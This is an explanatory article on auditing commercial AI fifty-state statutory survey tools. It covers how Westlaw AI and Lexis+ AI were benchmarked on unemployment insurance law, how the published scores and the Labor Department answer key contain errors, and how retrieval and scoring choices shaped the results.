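# Auditing commercial legal AI tools whose statutory sources and search methods are undisclosed

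## What AI statutory survey tools do and what their vendors disclose

A statutory survey compares how the laws of many jurisdictions answer the same question. In the United States, it usually covers the fifty states, and lawyers call it a "fifty-state survey". A company that hires in several states needs one to learn which employment rules apply in each. A legislator drafting a bill may want to see how other states have worded theirs, and scholars use surveys to track how a type of law spreads.

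Surveys take a long time to make by hand because somebody has to read every state's code, and each state arranges and words its code differently. For example, the US Department of Labor compares state unemployment insurance laws every year on more than a hundred points. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri et al., 2026) estimates that this takes teams of federal attorneys about six months and produces some 200 pages of tables. Researchers without such staff often start from a survey that someone else has published. BYU's law library guide, *Shortcuts for Creating 50 State Surveys*, points them to databases of these surveys, which are otherwise hard to find.

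Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, and its competitor LexisNexis now sell AI tools that they promise will produce a fifty-state survey in minutes. A smaller competitor, vLex, makes the same promise for its assistant Vincent in *50 State Survey*. When Afane and colleagues at Stanford tested the Westlaw and Lexis tools on unemployment law, the tools answered 58% and 64% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The team could not tell whether gaps in the database or faults in the search caused the errors, because neither company discloses the databases and search methods behind its tool.

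### From a question to a cited answer

Most legal AI products rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search step retrieves passages from a collection of legal texts, and a language model answers from those passages, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers from what it learned in training. Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel* (2026) describes a general research assistant that fits this pattern, in that it searches Westlaw's content and then returns a summary with a list of key cases, statutes and regulations. Afane and colleagues describe the workings of STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant, a research tool from the Stanford group that is a better guide to the finer steps.

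Extended benefits are additional weeks of payment available to people who have used up their regular unemployment benefits. Suppose a user asks whether Vermont requires claimants to have earned at least one and a half times the wages of their highest-earning quarter to qualify for them. The correct answer is no, although the Vermont code contains a sentence imposing that requirement.

An AI statutory survey tool searches a corpus, a body of texts that someone has to select. A state's official code is the text that the state issues or approves. An annotated code adds editors' notes, the history of each section and summaries of court decisions. An annotated code can also be the official code. LexisNexis (2013) counted 22 states or territories that had official contracts for the publication of their annotated codes, 18 of them with LexisNexis. Annotations give a search engine extra text to match.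 They may supply an everyday term that the statute lacks, or cause the tool to return an irrelevant section because an old case note mentions the topic.

The date of the copy matters too, since a code last updated in the spring lacks laws passed that summer. It also matters whether the tool includes regulations, the rules that agencies issue under a statute. Afane and colleagues found that in Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule on whether a claimant may look only for part-time work is in regulations or policy documents, so a tool that searches only statutes will miss it.

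Next, the software splits the corpus into passages, because fifty codes are too long for a model to process at once. Where it splits the text can change the answer. Section 1423 of Vermont's unemployment law puts the one-and-a-half-times rule in subsection (a)(3), for benefit years beginning from January 1988 until March 7, 1993. From that date on, subsection (a)(4) instead requires total wages to exceed 40 times the claimant's weekly benefit. If the software splits the text between the two subsections, the passage that matches the question almost word for word contains the old rule, and the law in force is in a different passage. To limit this problem, STARA preserves the hierarchy of the code and attaches to each provision its definitions, its cross-references and the provisions above it.

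The search may match words, or it may compare meanings by converting the question and every passage into lists of numbers and finding the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Many systems first filter the provisions to reduce the work. STARA's optional filter keeps only provisions that contain certain patterns of words, and Afane and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes removes valid provisions with unusual phrasing.

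A typical RAG system then ranks the passages and keeps a fixed number. If it keeps too few, it may miss an exception that reverses the rule; if it keeps too many, the model has to pick the right section out of many similar but wrong ones. In a fifty-state survey, even ten passages per state adds up to five hundred. STARA avoids the cutoff by having a language model classify every provision that passes the filter, but this is slow. One question across fifty states takes roughly 3.3 hours, or about 50 minutes with four tasks running at once. Speed alone doesn't show how much text a commercial product examines, because one that finishes in minutes might examine far less text or might belong to a large company that can run many more tasks in parallel.

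Finally, the model receives the question and the selected passages and writes an answer, which the software displays with links to the cited sections. The model can misinterpret even the right passage. For example, Utah's code bars the agency from recovering its attorney fees and costs when its own error caused an overpayment of benefits. This could be misread as forgiving the debt, but the claimant still owes the money.

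The links are more useful for checking a "yes" than a "no", because a user who doubts a "yes" can click through and read the section. A "no" often comes with no link, so checking it means searching that state's code again.

### Why statutes are hard to search

Legal codes are difficult to handle at every one of these steps because a section rarely contains its whole meaning. A rule about what an "employer" must do depends on a definition that may be chapters away, and that definition may refer to a federal statute or to a list of exempt farm workers and nonprofits. A search that finds the rule won't necessarily find the definition, which may share few words with the question.

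Codes also contain rules that no longer apply, such as Vermont's subsection (a)(3). Afane and colleagues give other examples. Michigan's code still sets out a benefit rate of 67% of after-tax weekly wages for benefit years beginning before October 1, 2000, and Indiana's still includes a formula for claims filed before July 2012. Because these passages are in the current code, even an up-to-date corpus will contain them, and only a date in the middle of a long sentence shows that they no longer apply. A question that does not specify whether old rules count has two defensible answers.

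The difficulty vendors discuss most is vocabulary. In Legal Current's *Westlaw Edge Feature Update*, which introduced an earlier Westlaw survey tool, the product director Lisa Mulrooney warned that with one wrong term "an on-point statute may be missed". Searching for synonyms is not always enough, because a statute may imply a rule without stating it. One question in the Stanford test was, in effect, whether a state leaves unemployment benefits unreduced when a claimant draws a pension unconnected with the recent jobs on which the claim is based. Colorado does, but its code only implies this exclusion, by listing the pensions that do reduce benefits, each on the condition that a "base period employer" contributed to it. A search for "excluded retirement payments" would therefore have little to match.

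### What Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis publish

Thomson Reuters calls its tool AI Jurisdictional Surveys. In the launch announcement, Thomson Reuters (2024) promised relevant statute language for each federal, state or territorial jurisdiction the user selects, and presented the tool as an aid to "accurate, thorough, and complete" research. *AALL CRIV Thomson Reuters Semiannual Call* (Jenkins, 2024), a law librarian's report of a company briefing, describes the surveys as covering statutes and regulations, with case law to follow. The next report under that title (Jenkins, 2025) mentions only statutory and regulatory components.

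Thomson Reuters' current help page, *AI jurisdictional surveys*, offers a "comprehensive and up-to-date survey of the law", but it does not name any codes, give a date to which any state's law is current, or describe the search. It gives unusually specific advice on wording, telling users to choose words they would expect to find in the statutes, leave out phrases such as "which states", and avoid proper names, which can "artificially focus the search". This advice suggests that the tool uses the user's words fairly directly in retrieval.

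More detail is available about Jurisdictional Surveys, an older product without "AI" in its name that uses no generative model. It finds statutes through subject tags applied by Westlaw's editors, so one tag gathers the different terms that states use for the same thing. Thomson Reuters' *Use Jurisdictional Surveys* lists its contents as the United States Code Annotated, all fifty states, the District of Columbia and the Code of Federal Regulations, but gives no dates. Readers would have to guess whether the AI tool searches the same collection.

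Westlaw also sells ready-made surveys that editors have compiled, including more than 580 on statutes. Thomson Reuters states in *50 State Surveys* that it updates their information once a year. This is the clearest statement about how current the surveys are in any of its survey marketing cited here, but it does not apply to the AI tool.

Outsiders easily confuse these products. Afane and colleagues quote the page for the ready-made surveys as if it advertised the AI tool. They also criticize the AI tools' "secret sauce", but in Thomson Reuters' *Introducing Jurisdictional Surveys on Westlaw Edge* that phrase refers to the editors' subject tags. Neither mistake affects their test scores, but the promise of having "found everything on your topic", which they paraphrase to criticize the AI tool, was made about a different product.

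LexisNexis offers a feature called Survey of Laws and Regulations in Protégé, its AI assistant. LexisNexis' *Cut Multi-State Legal Research from Weeks to Minutes with Lexis+ AI* (2025) describes how a user types a request, accepts or adjusts a suggested refinement, and receives a chart of summaries with links to the full text. The company promises a "complete 50-state survey in just minutes". It says attorneys can check the reliability of each summary by following the link to the legal text, but this doesn't address states whose law the search failed to find.

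*LexisNexis Semiannual Update January 2025* (Simon, 2026), a law librarian's account of a December 2025 briefing, reports that the survey covers statutes and administrative codes. LexisNexis describes its wider collection more fully. Its *Legal AI for research and legal strategy* lists the types of material behind its AI research and calls the primary law "continuously updated". Its *Lexis Premium Content* names titles, among them Deering's California Codes Annotated and the official California regulations. Both describe the database as a whole and do not specify which of those titles the survey feature searches or how current each one is.

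Simon reports that LexisNexis's Protégé has a Guided Research mode, which shows users the AI's research plan and lets them change its key questions before it runs. The plan is not a record of the passages retrieved, however, and Simon presents Guided Research separately from the survey feature. She advises librarians to ask LexisNexis about its testing methods and quality metrics.

Some of the marketing has become more careful. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* found that a 2024 LexisNexis post first advertised "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" but now has "Trustworthy" in the title instead. Thomson Reuters likewise went from claiming to avoid hallucinations to claiming to reduce them. For surveys, though, hallucinations are a lesser worry than omissions, because a tool can cite only real statutes and still leave out nine states.

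The two companies also give users different advice and limits for writing questions, which complicates any comparison. UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026) describes an informal trial in which a librarian asked both AI tools to "Create a 50 state survey" on intentional infliction of emotional distress. Protégé reported no statutes or regulations for most states. AI Jurisdictional Surveys returned entries for more states, and the older tag-based tool returned results for all fifty. Courts rather than legislatures created most of the law on this subject, so Protégé's sparse answer may well have been more accurate. The prompt also used a form of request that LexisNexis recommends and Thomson Reuters tells its users to avoid. Length limits differ too, and Afane and colleagues had 5,000 characters for a question in Lexis but 300 in Westlaw.

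Product names have changed since the Stanford test, which refers to "Westlaw AI" and "Lexis+ AI". In February 2026, LexisNexis (2026) announced the general release of Lexis+ with Protégé, which builds on Lexis+ AI, and the survey tool now appears under Protégé Ask. Thomson Reuters offers AI Jurisdictional Surveys as a "skill" in its assistant CoCounsel, for customers who also subscribe to Westlaw. BriefGlance's *Supio & Westlaw Link AI, Forging a Unified PI Law Workflow* (2026) also places AI Jurisdictional Surveys in Westlaw Advantage. In August, Thomson Reuters (2026) released a new generation of CoCounsel Legal, built on software from the AI company Anthropic, and promised "transparent reasoning" and traceable authority. The announcement does not mention the survey tool, so it is unclear how much of the tested system is still in use.

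### How testers score a survey

A tester without access to a tool's corpus or search method can still compare its answers with an answer key. Suppose 20 of the 50 states have a certain law. A tool answers "yes" for 25 states, and 15 of those answers are right. The other 10 are false positives, because those states lack the law. The 5 states that have the law but that the tool missed are false negatives.

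Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, here 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the states with the law that the tool found: 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a tool needs to do well on both to get a high F1. Accuracy is the share of all fifty answers that are right, including correct "no" answers. The tool in the example has 15 correct "yes" answers and 20 correct "no" answers, so its accuracy is 35 out of 50. Two extreme tools tested on the same 50 states show how far the measures can differ.

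| Tool | "Yes" answers | Of which right | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool above | 25 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Answers "yes" for every state | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Answers "yes" only when nearly certain | 6 | 6 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The cautious tool has the best accuracy of the three but misses 14 of the 20 laws. It is probably the worst of the three for a lawyer checking whether a client complies everywhere, because each missed law looks the same as a state with no such law. False positives take time to check, but they usually come with a citation that the lawyer can open and reject.

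## How Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI were tested on unemployment insurance law

Scoring a fifty-state survey requires an answer key for all fifty states, and making one from scratch is as much work as making the survey. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, avoided most of that work by starting from the US Department of Labor's annual comparison of state unemployment insurance laws. They turned its tables into LaborBench, a benchmark of questions with known answers. The 2026 Stanford test of Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI used its yes-or-no questions.

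### From the Labor Department's tables to yes-or-no questions

Unemployment insurance suits this purpose because the states run it jointly with the federal government. Every state must address the same minimum set of issues, and many provisions follow the Federal Unemployment Tax Act (FUTA), so the department's lawyers can compare the states in tables. The 2023 edition, which Hariri and Ho used, has 86 tables. Most have 53 rows, one each for the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands.

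Hariri and Ho wrote a question for each column and left a blank for the name of the state. For example, one table shows which states let claimants choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits, so its column became a question about whether a given state allows this. The question includes, as context, the text that introduces the table in the department's publication. The full benchmark has about 3,700 questions, some of which ask for a number or a short text.

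Many of the department's tables list only the states that depart from a norm. Under FUTA, a business generally counts as an employer if it pays $1,500 in wages in a quarter or employs someone on at least one day in each of 20 different weeks. One table lists the states with a different rule, such as Alaska, where employing someone at any time is enough, and California, where the threshold is a payroll of over $100. Hariri and Ho used this table to ask whether a state defines "employer" differently from FUTA. The answer is "yes" for the states in the table and "no" for the rest. They added 1,272 yes-or-no questions derived from the tables, most of them about whether a state's statutes expressly address a subject.

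This method makes a "no" less reliable than a "yes", which requires the department's lawyers to have found something and entered it. A state may be a "no" only because it is absent from a table, so if the lawyers overlooked its law, the benchmark marks a tool wrong for finding it. The U.S. Department of Labor cautions in the preface to an earlier edition of its *Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2021) that the work is "not an official interpretation" of state law, and asks states to send corrections.

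Hariri and Ho first tried the yes-or-no questions on ordinary RAG systems. They collected the 2023 versions of all fifty states' statutes and 45 states' regulations, to match the answers, and kept only the sections on unemployment insurance. For each question, the software found the five best-matching passages and gave a language model the full sections that contained them. The team combined four search methods with five models from 2024, but did not test every pairing.

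On average, these systems answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% for models without retrieval. Retrieval raised recall from 0.52 to 0.81 but precision only from 0.45 to 0.57. With retrieval, the models missed far fewer laws but still often mistook a related provision for the one in question.

### The three systems and their scores

Afane and three colleagues, including Hariri and Ho, published their test of the commercial tools in March 2026. It has 1,647 questions of 40 types. That is fewer than the 2,000 needed to cover every type for all 50 states. Michigan, for example, has 31 of the 40 types.

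In Lexis+ AI, the team chose the option that surveys all states at once, and the 5,000-character limit was long enough for the benchmark's full context. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters, so the team shortened the context. The team also tested a third system, STARA, which searched statutes but not regulations. They ran it on eight batches of five question types and wrote a keyword filter for each batch.

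Westlaw AI began its answer for a state with "TRUE" or "FALSE", as the prompts requested. On at least one question, Lexis+ AI instead returned a list of states with a summary of each state's law, and the team counted any state missing from the list as a "no".

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | not given |
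| Ordinary RAG | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 | not given |
| Westlaw AI | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 596 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 97 |
| STARA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 181 |
| STARA, corrected | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 46 |

In the last row, STARA gets credit for 135 laws that the Labor Department's tables omit. Afane and colleagues did not check the commercial tools' answers in the same way across the benchmark, so it is fair to compare those tools only with STARA's uncorrected row.

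Westlaw AI found 91% of the laws in the answer key, while Lexis+ AI found only 29%. But Lexis+ AI's "yes" answers were correct more often, 69% of the time compared with half the time for Westlaw AI.

Individual questions show the same pattern. States usually decide whether a claimant has earned enough by looking at earnings in the first four of the last five completed quarters. An "alternative base period" lets claimants who fall short use a different period, usually the most recent four quarters. The Labor Department lists 38 states that offer one. Westlaw AI answered "yes" for 49 states, including 37 of the 38. Lexis+ AI named 19 states, 15 of them on the list.

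Another question was whether employers can lower their unemployment tax rate by making voluntary payments into the state's fund. The department lists 28 states that allow this. Westlaw AI found 24 of them but also named 16 other states, all of which Afane and colleagues checked and judged wrong. Lexis+ AI found eight and named no others. STARA also found 24, with one false positive.

The published table mislabels the row for ordinary RAG. Afane and colleagues call it the best-performing system from the earlier study, but the figures match the average of all the systems that used retrieval. The best accuracy Hariri and Ho reported was 72% and the best F1 was 0.69, from two different pairings of search method and model. Against those best results, STARA's lead over ordinary RAG in accuracy is about 11 percentage points rather than 17, and the commercial tools are further behind. Lexis+ AI's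 F1 is lower than the 0.48 that the earlier study's models averaged without retrieval, although its accuracy is ten percentage points higher than theirs.

### Checking the scores against a tool that always answers "yes"

Afane and colleagues conclude that Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI both have a lower F1 than the baseline, a hypothetical tool that answers "yes" to every question. That is true of Lexis+ AI but probably not of Westlaw AI, because the baseline's scores do not fit the rest of the table.

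A tool that always answers "yes" has perfect recall, and its precision equals b, the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". The published table doesn't give b, but readers can calculate it from a system's accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (R).

The system's errors are of two kinds. It misses some true "yes" cases, and these misses make up b × (1 − R) of all questions. It also gives some wrong "yes" answers. Its correct "yes" answers make up b × R of all questions, and for each of these there are (1 − P) ÷ P wrong ones. Together, the two kinds of error must equal the overall error rate, 1 − A:

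1 − A = b × [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) ÷ P]

Solving for b gives:

b = (1 − A) ÷ [1 − R + R × (1 − P) ÷ P]

For Westlaw AI, the share of correct answers that are "yes" is 0.42 ÷ [0.09 + 0.91 × 1] = 0.42. Ordinary RAG and uncorrected STARA also give 0.42, and Lexis+ AI gives 0.43, which could differ only because of rounding. All four rows therefore imply that about 42% of the correct answers are "yes", but the baseline row implies 50%. In their introduction, Afane and colleagues give the baseline yet another F1, 73%, which implies 57%.

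A tool that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 2b ÷ (1 + b), where b is the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", so whether Westlaw AI beats it depends on the value chosen for b.

| Share of correct answers that are "yes" | Where the figure comes from | F1 of always answering "yes" | Westlaw AI (0.64) | Lexis+ AI (0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | The scores of the four systems | 0.59 | above | below |
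| 0.50 | The baseline row | 0.67 | below | below |
| 0.57 | The F1 in the introduction | 0.73 | below | below |

The four systems' scores come from a key with 42% "yes" answers, so 0.59 is the right figure to compare them with. The team may have scored the baseline row on the corrected key instead. About 692 of the 1,647 answers were originally "yes", and adding the 135 laws that the department omitted brings the total to 827, or 50%. This is only an inference from the numbers, and it doesn't explain the 73%.

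However, beating this baseline on F1 is not much of an achievement. The correct answer was "yes" for 42% of questions, so a tool that always answered "no" would be right 58% of the time, the same as Westlaw AI. Lexis+ AI was six points more accurate. The scores also imply that Westlaw AI leaned toward "yes", giving that answer to about 76% of questions, while Lexis+ AI leaned toward "no", answering "yes" to only about 18%.

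The error counts also suggest that Westlaw AI was tested on fewer than the full 1,647 questions. If its 596 wrong "yes" answers were half of all its "yes" answers, about 596 others were correct. Recall of 0.91 then means it missed about 59 laws, for a total of 655 errors. If those errors were 42% of its answers, it was asked about 1,560 questions. Allowing for rounding, the range is roughly 1,530 to 1,590, or about 60 to 120 fewer than 1,647. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that the character limit kept them from testing "certain complex questions" but do not say how many. If they left these questions out of the score, Westlaw AI had a slightly easier test than the other two tools.

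Some of STARA's figures do not match either. Afane and colleagues report 181 false positives and 69 missed laws, which would make its accuracy 85% rather than 83%. Discrepancies of this size don't change the ranking, but they are a reason to give little weight to differences of one or two points.

### A worked example: deducting food-stamp debts

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, sometimes pays a household too much. Federal law lets states recover the overpayment from the recipient's unemployment benefits. The benchmark question is whether each state's own law authorizes this deduction. The U.S. Department of Labor's 2021 list includes 28 states whose laws do, among them Alabama but not Alaska. The department adds that a state's unemployment and SNAP agencies must also make an agreement before they can use this power.

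Alabama's Section 25-11-14 plainly requires people claiming unemployment benefits to disclose SNAP debts and authorizes the state to "deduct and withhold" the money from their benefits. STARA cited this section in a two-sentence answer. Westlaw AI also answered "yes" but added irrelevant references. Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list, which counted as a false negative.

For Alaska, where the correct answer is "no", Westlaw AI answered "yes" and cited four provisions:

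- a statute on deducting child support from unemployment benefits
- a statute on arrangements with other states and federal agencies for paying benefits
- a statute on recovering unemployment benefits that the state paid by mistake
- a SNAP regulation on collecting debts within that program.

None of the statutes allows Alaska to deduct a SNAP debt from unemployment benefits. Westlaw AI's explanation correctly described the first statute as covering child support, but treated it as a sign that the state can make deductions "when authorized by law or agreement".

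The answer also stated that Alaska has this authority if its two agencies agree to implement it. This condition closely follows the Labor Department's introduction to its table, which LaborBench supplies as context. Afane and colleagues do not print the shortened prompt they gave Westlaw AI for this question, but it probably included the condition. If so, the tool presented background about federal law from the prompt as a feature of Alaska's law.

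Afane and colleagues write that Lexis+ AI failed to capture valid authority in both states, but by their own account Alaska has none, so Lexis+ AI was right to leave it out.

Across all the states, Westlaw AI had 21 apparent false positives on this question. One was correct, because the department's table had omitted the state's law. The other 20 repeated the mistakes it made for Alaska, such as reading a child-support statute as if it covered SNAP debts. If the 2023 list is the same as the 2021 one, the recorded answer is "no" for only 22 states, and Westlaw AI answered "yes" for all but one of them, so it would have been almost no help in identifying the states that lack this power.

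Lexis+ AI named only Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont. All three are on the department's list, so it had no false positives. But for New Hampshire it cited a statute on self-employment assistance, a program for unemployed people starting a business, and said that the statute "does not explicitly address SNAP overissuances". The benchmark counted this as a correct "yes" even though the citation did not support it.

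Judged against the 2021 list, Lexis+ AI would have been right for 25 of the 50 states, 22 of which were states without the law that it left out. Westlaw AI would have been right for at most 29. Answering "yes" for every state would have been right for 28.

### How fair the comparison was

Westlaw AI's 300-character prompt limit put it at a disadvantage. One question was whether a state's rules on farm workers differ from the federal ones. The prompt for Lexis+ AI and STARA was more than 1,500 characters long and defined farm labor and farms and specified which differences matter. Westlaw AI's prompt contained the federal thresholds and an instruction to answer "TRUE" only if the state's thresholds or weeks differed.

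Missing context matters most when a question has more than one reasonable reading. Westlaw AI reported that 41 states define "employer" differently from FUTA. Afane and colleagues object that these states use the same thresholds as federal law. But they also note that states with identical thresholds may have different exemptions for farm workers, domestic workers or nonprofits, and that a survey question should specify whether such differences count. A tool that counted these differences would have answered "yes" for states marked "no" in the benchmark.

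Westlaw's customers face the same limit, however, so the test is reasonable evidence of what a user would get from asking these questions. It is weaker evidence of the quality of Westlaw's search or its language model. The limit also can't explain Lexis+ AI's results, because Lexis+ AI received the full context and still missed 71% of the laws.

A more serious problem is that one of the two pairs of prompts that Afane and colleagues print contains two different questions, although they write that the questions were identical across systems and only the context differed. Under the heading of alcohol and drug provisions, the printed question for STARA and Lexis+ AI is whether a state's unemployment law deals specifically with alcohol, illegal drugs and testing for them. The printed question for Westlaw AI is whether the state considers "employers other than the last employer" when it disqualifies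 someone for gross misconduct.

The paper may have printed the wrong prompt. If the printed prompt was really used, Westlaw AI was scored on a question it never received. This one mistake would have a limited effect, since a single question type covers at most about 50 of the 1,647 questions. Even if it turned 50 correct answers into wrong ones, fixing it would raise Westlaw AI's accuracy only from 58% to about 61%. Whether the other 38 pairs match matters more, and readers cannot check that from the two printed examples.

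The farm-labor prompt also used some of Westlaw AI's 300 characters on words that may not have helped its search, such as "Return TRUE or FALSE" and "FUTA baseline", which state codes are unlikely to contain. If the tool searches for the user's words fairly directly, these phrases may have made its results worse. The effect is hard to predict even for identical prompts, since UNC Law Library found in its informal trial that Westlaw and Lexis generated different synonyms from the same request.

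The test also does not match the purpose of the tools. A survey tool collects statutes for a lawyer to read, and a lawyer who opened Westlaw AI's citations for Alaska would soon see that they concern other debts. Scoring only the "yes" or "no" is harsh on a tool that gathers too much. But besides gathering related law, Westlaw AI incorrectly answered that Alaska has the power in question.

The Stanford systems probably had an easier search than the commercial tools. Hariri and Ho limited their RAG systems to unemployment law before searching, and STARA's filters steered it toward provisions on unemployment insurance. Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI often cited laws from other fields, such as employment discrimination and workers' compensation, which suggests that they searched much more widely. Some of their errors may therefore come from a harder task rather than a worse method. However, Afane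 and colleagues report that STARA also retrieved the right unemployment statutes when they let it search complete codes, though they don't give scores for those runs.

Another concern is that the team wrote STARA's filters with the benchmark's questions in mind. One filter looks for phrases such as "voluntary contribution", "inverse chronological" and "twenty week", each of which matches a question in its batch. A filter cannot find laws that an unfiltered search would miss, and it can remove valid ones. But a good filter also removes irrelevant provisions that the model might mistake for an answer, which can raise precision. The team did not set aside any questions to test STARA with filters written in advance, so its 83% reflects how it performs when experts prepare it for known questions, and it might do worse on a lawyer's new question.

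The dates of the laws may not match either. Hariri and Ho paired the 2023 answers with 2023 codes, but nobody outside the companies could make Westlaw AI or Lexis+ AI search the law of that year. If a state changed a rule between the department's survey and the test, a commercial tool that correctly reported the current rule would have been marked wrong. Unemployment laws change often enough that the department updates its tables every year, but Afane and colleagues do not estimate how many questions this affected.

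The number of questions also makes the results look more precise than they are. The 1,647 questions are not independent, because a tool that misunderstands one question type can make the same mistake in twenty states, as Westlaw AI did with SNAP debts. The margin of error on each accuracy score is therefore larger than the two and a half percentage points or so that independent questions would give. The results depend heavily on how each tool handled 40 topics, so a different set of topics might easily change the six-point gap between Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI. It would be much less likely to close STARA's lead of 19 points over Lexis+ AI or 25 over Westlaw AI.

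Finally, the researchers tested their own tool against its competitors on their own benchmark. Daniel Ho co-wrote the STARA paper, the LaborBench paper and the 2026 test, and Hariri co-wrote the last two. Afane and colleagues mention the connection to STARA and cite the earlier papers. They had little control over the benchmark's answers, which came from the Labor Department, but they wrote the prompts and filters and decided whose errors to recheck. Those decisions mostly favored STARA and probably inflated its lead, but they do little to explain why Lexis+ AI failed to list Alabama, whose statute expressly authorizes the deduction.

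## When the answer key is wrong

Before asking why a tool gave a wrong answer, a tester has to be sure that the answer was wrong. STARA answered that West Virginia can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, and Afane and colleagues found that section 21A-6-17 of the state's code authorizes the deduction. But the Labor Department's table mistakenly omitted West Virginia, so the answer counted as a false positive. Someone who trusted the table would have searched for a passage that STARA had misread.

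A wrong "yes" in the key does similar damage, because the tester then looks for a gap in the database when there was no law to find. Such mistakes are hard to catch because the department's tables do not cite the laws behind their entries. To check their systems' citations, Hariri and Ho had to find the relevant law themselves for each of 30 sampled answers.

### What the recheck of STARA found

Afane and colleagues compared all 181 of STARA's apparent false positives with the state codes.

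| Result of the check | Answers |
|---|---|
| Real provision missing from the Labor Department's tables | 135 |
| Reasoning error by STARA | 44 |
| Citation from the wrong state | 2 |

Credit for the 135 is what raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

The team first noticed the problem on the question about self-employment assistance. The department listed ten states. STARA found nine of them and five more. Maryland and Vermont had active programs, while California and Washington had only laws authorizing one, which was enough under the department's own definition. Minnesota is more of a judgment call. Its CLIMB program pays benefits during entrepreneurial training, and Afane and colleagues accepted it as "functionally equivalent".

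The largest group of omissions concerns waivers, the rules on when a state forgives an overpayment of benefits. Six other topics that the team lists by state account for 52 of the 135 omissions, including 16 on retirement payments and 12 on alcohol and drugs. The other 83 cover waivers and any remaining topics.

They also cluster by state. Michigan had nine among its 31 questions (29%), while Arizona and Kentucky had none. Afane and colleagues suggest that the department's lawyers missed provisions that had unusual wording or appeared in definitions and cross-references.

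### Some omissions are open to dispute

California's section 1375 allows a waiver when the claimant was not at fault and recovery would be "against equity and good conscience", or when the employer induced the overpayment. The department's table marks California only under "financial hardship", so Afane and colleagues count both grounds as missing from it.

The employer ground does seem to be missing, but the financial hardship ground may be there under a different name. According to California EDD's *Overpayments and Penalties*, the state's unemployment agency decides waivers based on family income. From July 2025 through June 2026, a single person qualifies with an average monthly income of up to $1,587. The department's lawyers could reasonably have called that financial hardship.

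The table was also never meant to be complete. The 2022 edition of the U.S. Department of Labor's *Overpayments* chapter introduces it as a list of "some of the reasons" for which states may waive recovery. The chapter names ten states that have no waiver provisions. Twenty-five of the other 40 have only one reason marked. If the 2023 table works the same way, a blank for one of those 40 states means only that the department did not list that reason, but the benchmark treats the blank as a "no".

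At least one correction looks wrong. STARA reported that Missouri has an alternative base period, citing section 288.501, and Afane and colleagues accepted this as a law the US Labor Department had missed. They mention that the section has conditions tied to the federal stimulus act of 2009. One is that it does not take effect until the US Secretary of Labor certifies it. Justia's *2020 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2020) includes an official note that this had not happened as of 2016, and FindLaw's *Extension of benefits*, updated in January 2025, still includes the condition. Unless certification came later, the department was right to leave Missouri out.

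Timing could explain a few more. The U.S. Department of Labor's 2021 edition gave the law as of January 1, and the 2023 edition probably did the same. Afane and colleagues print a section of Utah's code that includes an amendment from the 2023 legislative session, so some of their texts are probably newer than the key. But timing is unlikely to explain much, since the omitted provisions they quote from California and Missouri date from 1994 and 2009.

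These doubts make the correction smaller but don't overturn it. Even if a third of the 135 corrections were wrong, the key would still have errors on 90 questions, more than 5% of the benchmark, and STARA's accuracy would be about 89%.

### Expired rules and rules outside the statutes

Many of STARA's 44 reasoning errors involve expired rules, such as Michigan's old benefit formula, and the prompts did not specify whether expired rules count. If all 44 errors involved expired rules and the team had accepted them as correct, STARA's corrected accuracy would have been about 94%. Marking them wrong is better for a survey of current law, because a lawyer who relied on the old Michigan formula would calculate the wrong benefit.

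But the team was inconsistent about laws that were not in effect. STARA lost credit for the Michigan rule, which had stopped applying, but gained credit for the Missouri rule, which apparently never took effect. A tester can avoid this inconsistency by asking which rules were in force on a specific date.

Rules that exist only in regulations cause a different scoring problem. The department's tables include them, marking a regulation with "R" and an administrative interpretation with "I", but STARA searched only statutes, so it could not find them. These omissions matter to a user as much as any others, but they don't measure how well STARA searches the texts it has. They count more against the commercial tools, because both companies advertise surveys that include regulations.

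The recheck has the same problem in Wyoming's case. Wyoming's statute defines the usual base period and lets a state commission specify another by regulation. STARA treated this provision as an alternative base period, and Afane and colleagues marked the answer wrong because they had no evidence that the commission had created one. If such a regulation exists, the answer was right, although the statute alone did not justify it. Testers could score these cases separately if the key recorded whether each "yes" rests on a statute, a regulation or an agency's interpretation.

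### How far the commercial scores could move

Afane and colleagues fully rechecked only STARA. They say that Westlaw AI had too many apparent false positives (596) to review by hand, and that Lexis+ AI had only 97, many of which overlapped with STARA's. For these two tools, they checked a sample of three questions and found that 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives were correct, as were 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8.

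The appendices add two more questions. On whether states calculate benefits from wages in several quarters, Westlaw AI got 6 of 21 right and Lexis+ AI got 2 of 5. On voluntary contributions, Westlaw AI gave 16 wrong answers. With both questions included, the totals are 11 of 84 right for Westlaw AI (13%) and 5 of 13 for Lexis+ AI (38%). Westlaw AI's 11 may be one too high, because the main text counts one of its disputed answers on alternative base periods as right, while an appendix describes all 12 as errors.

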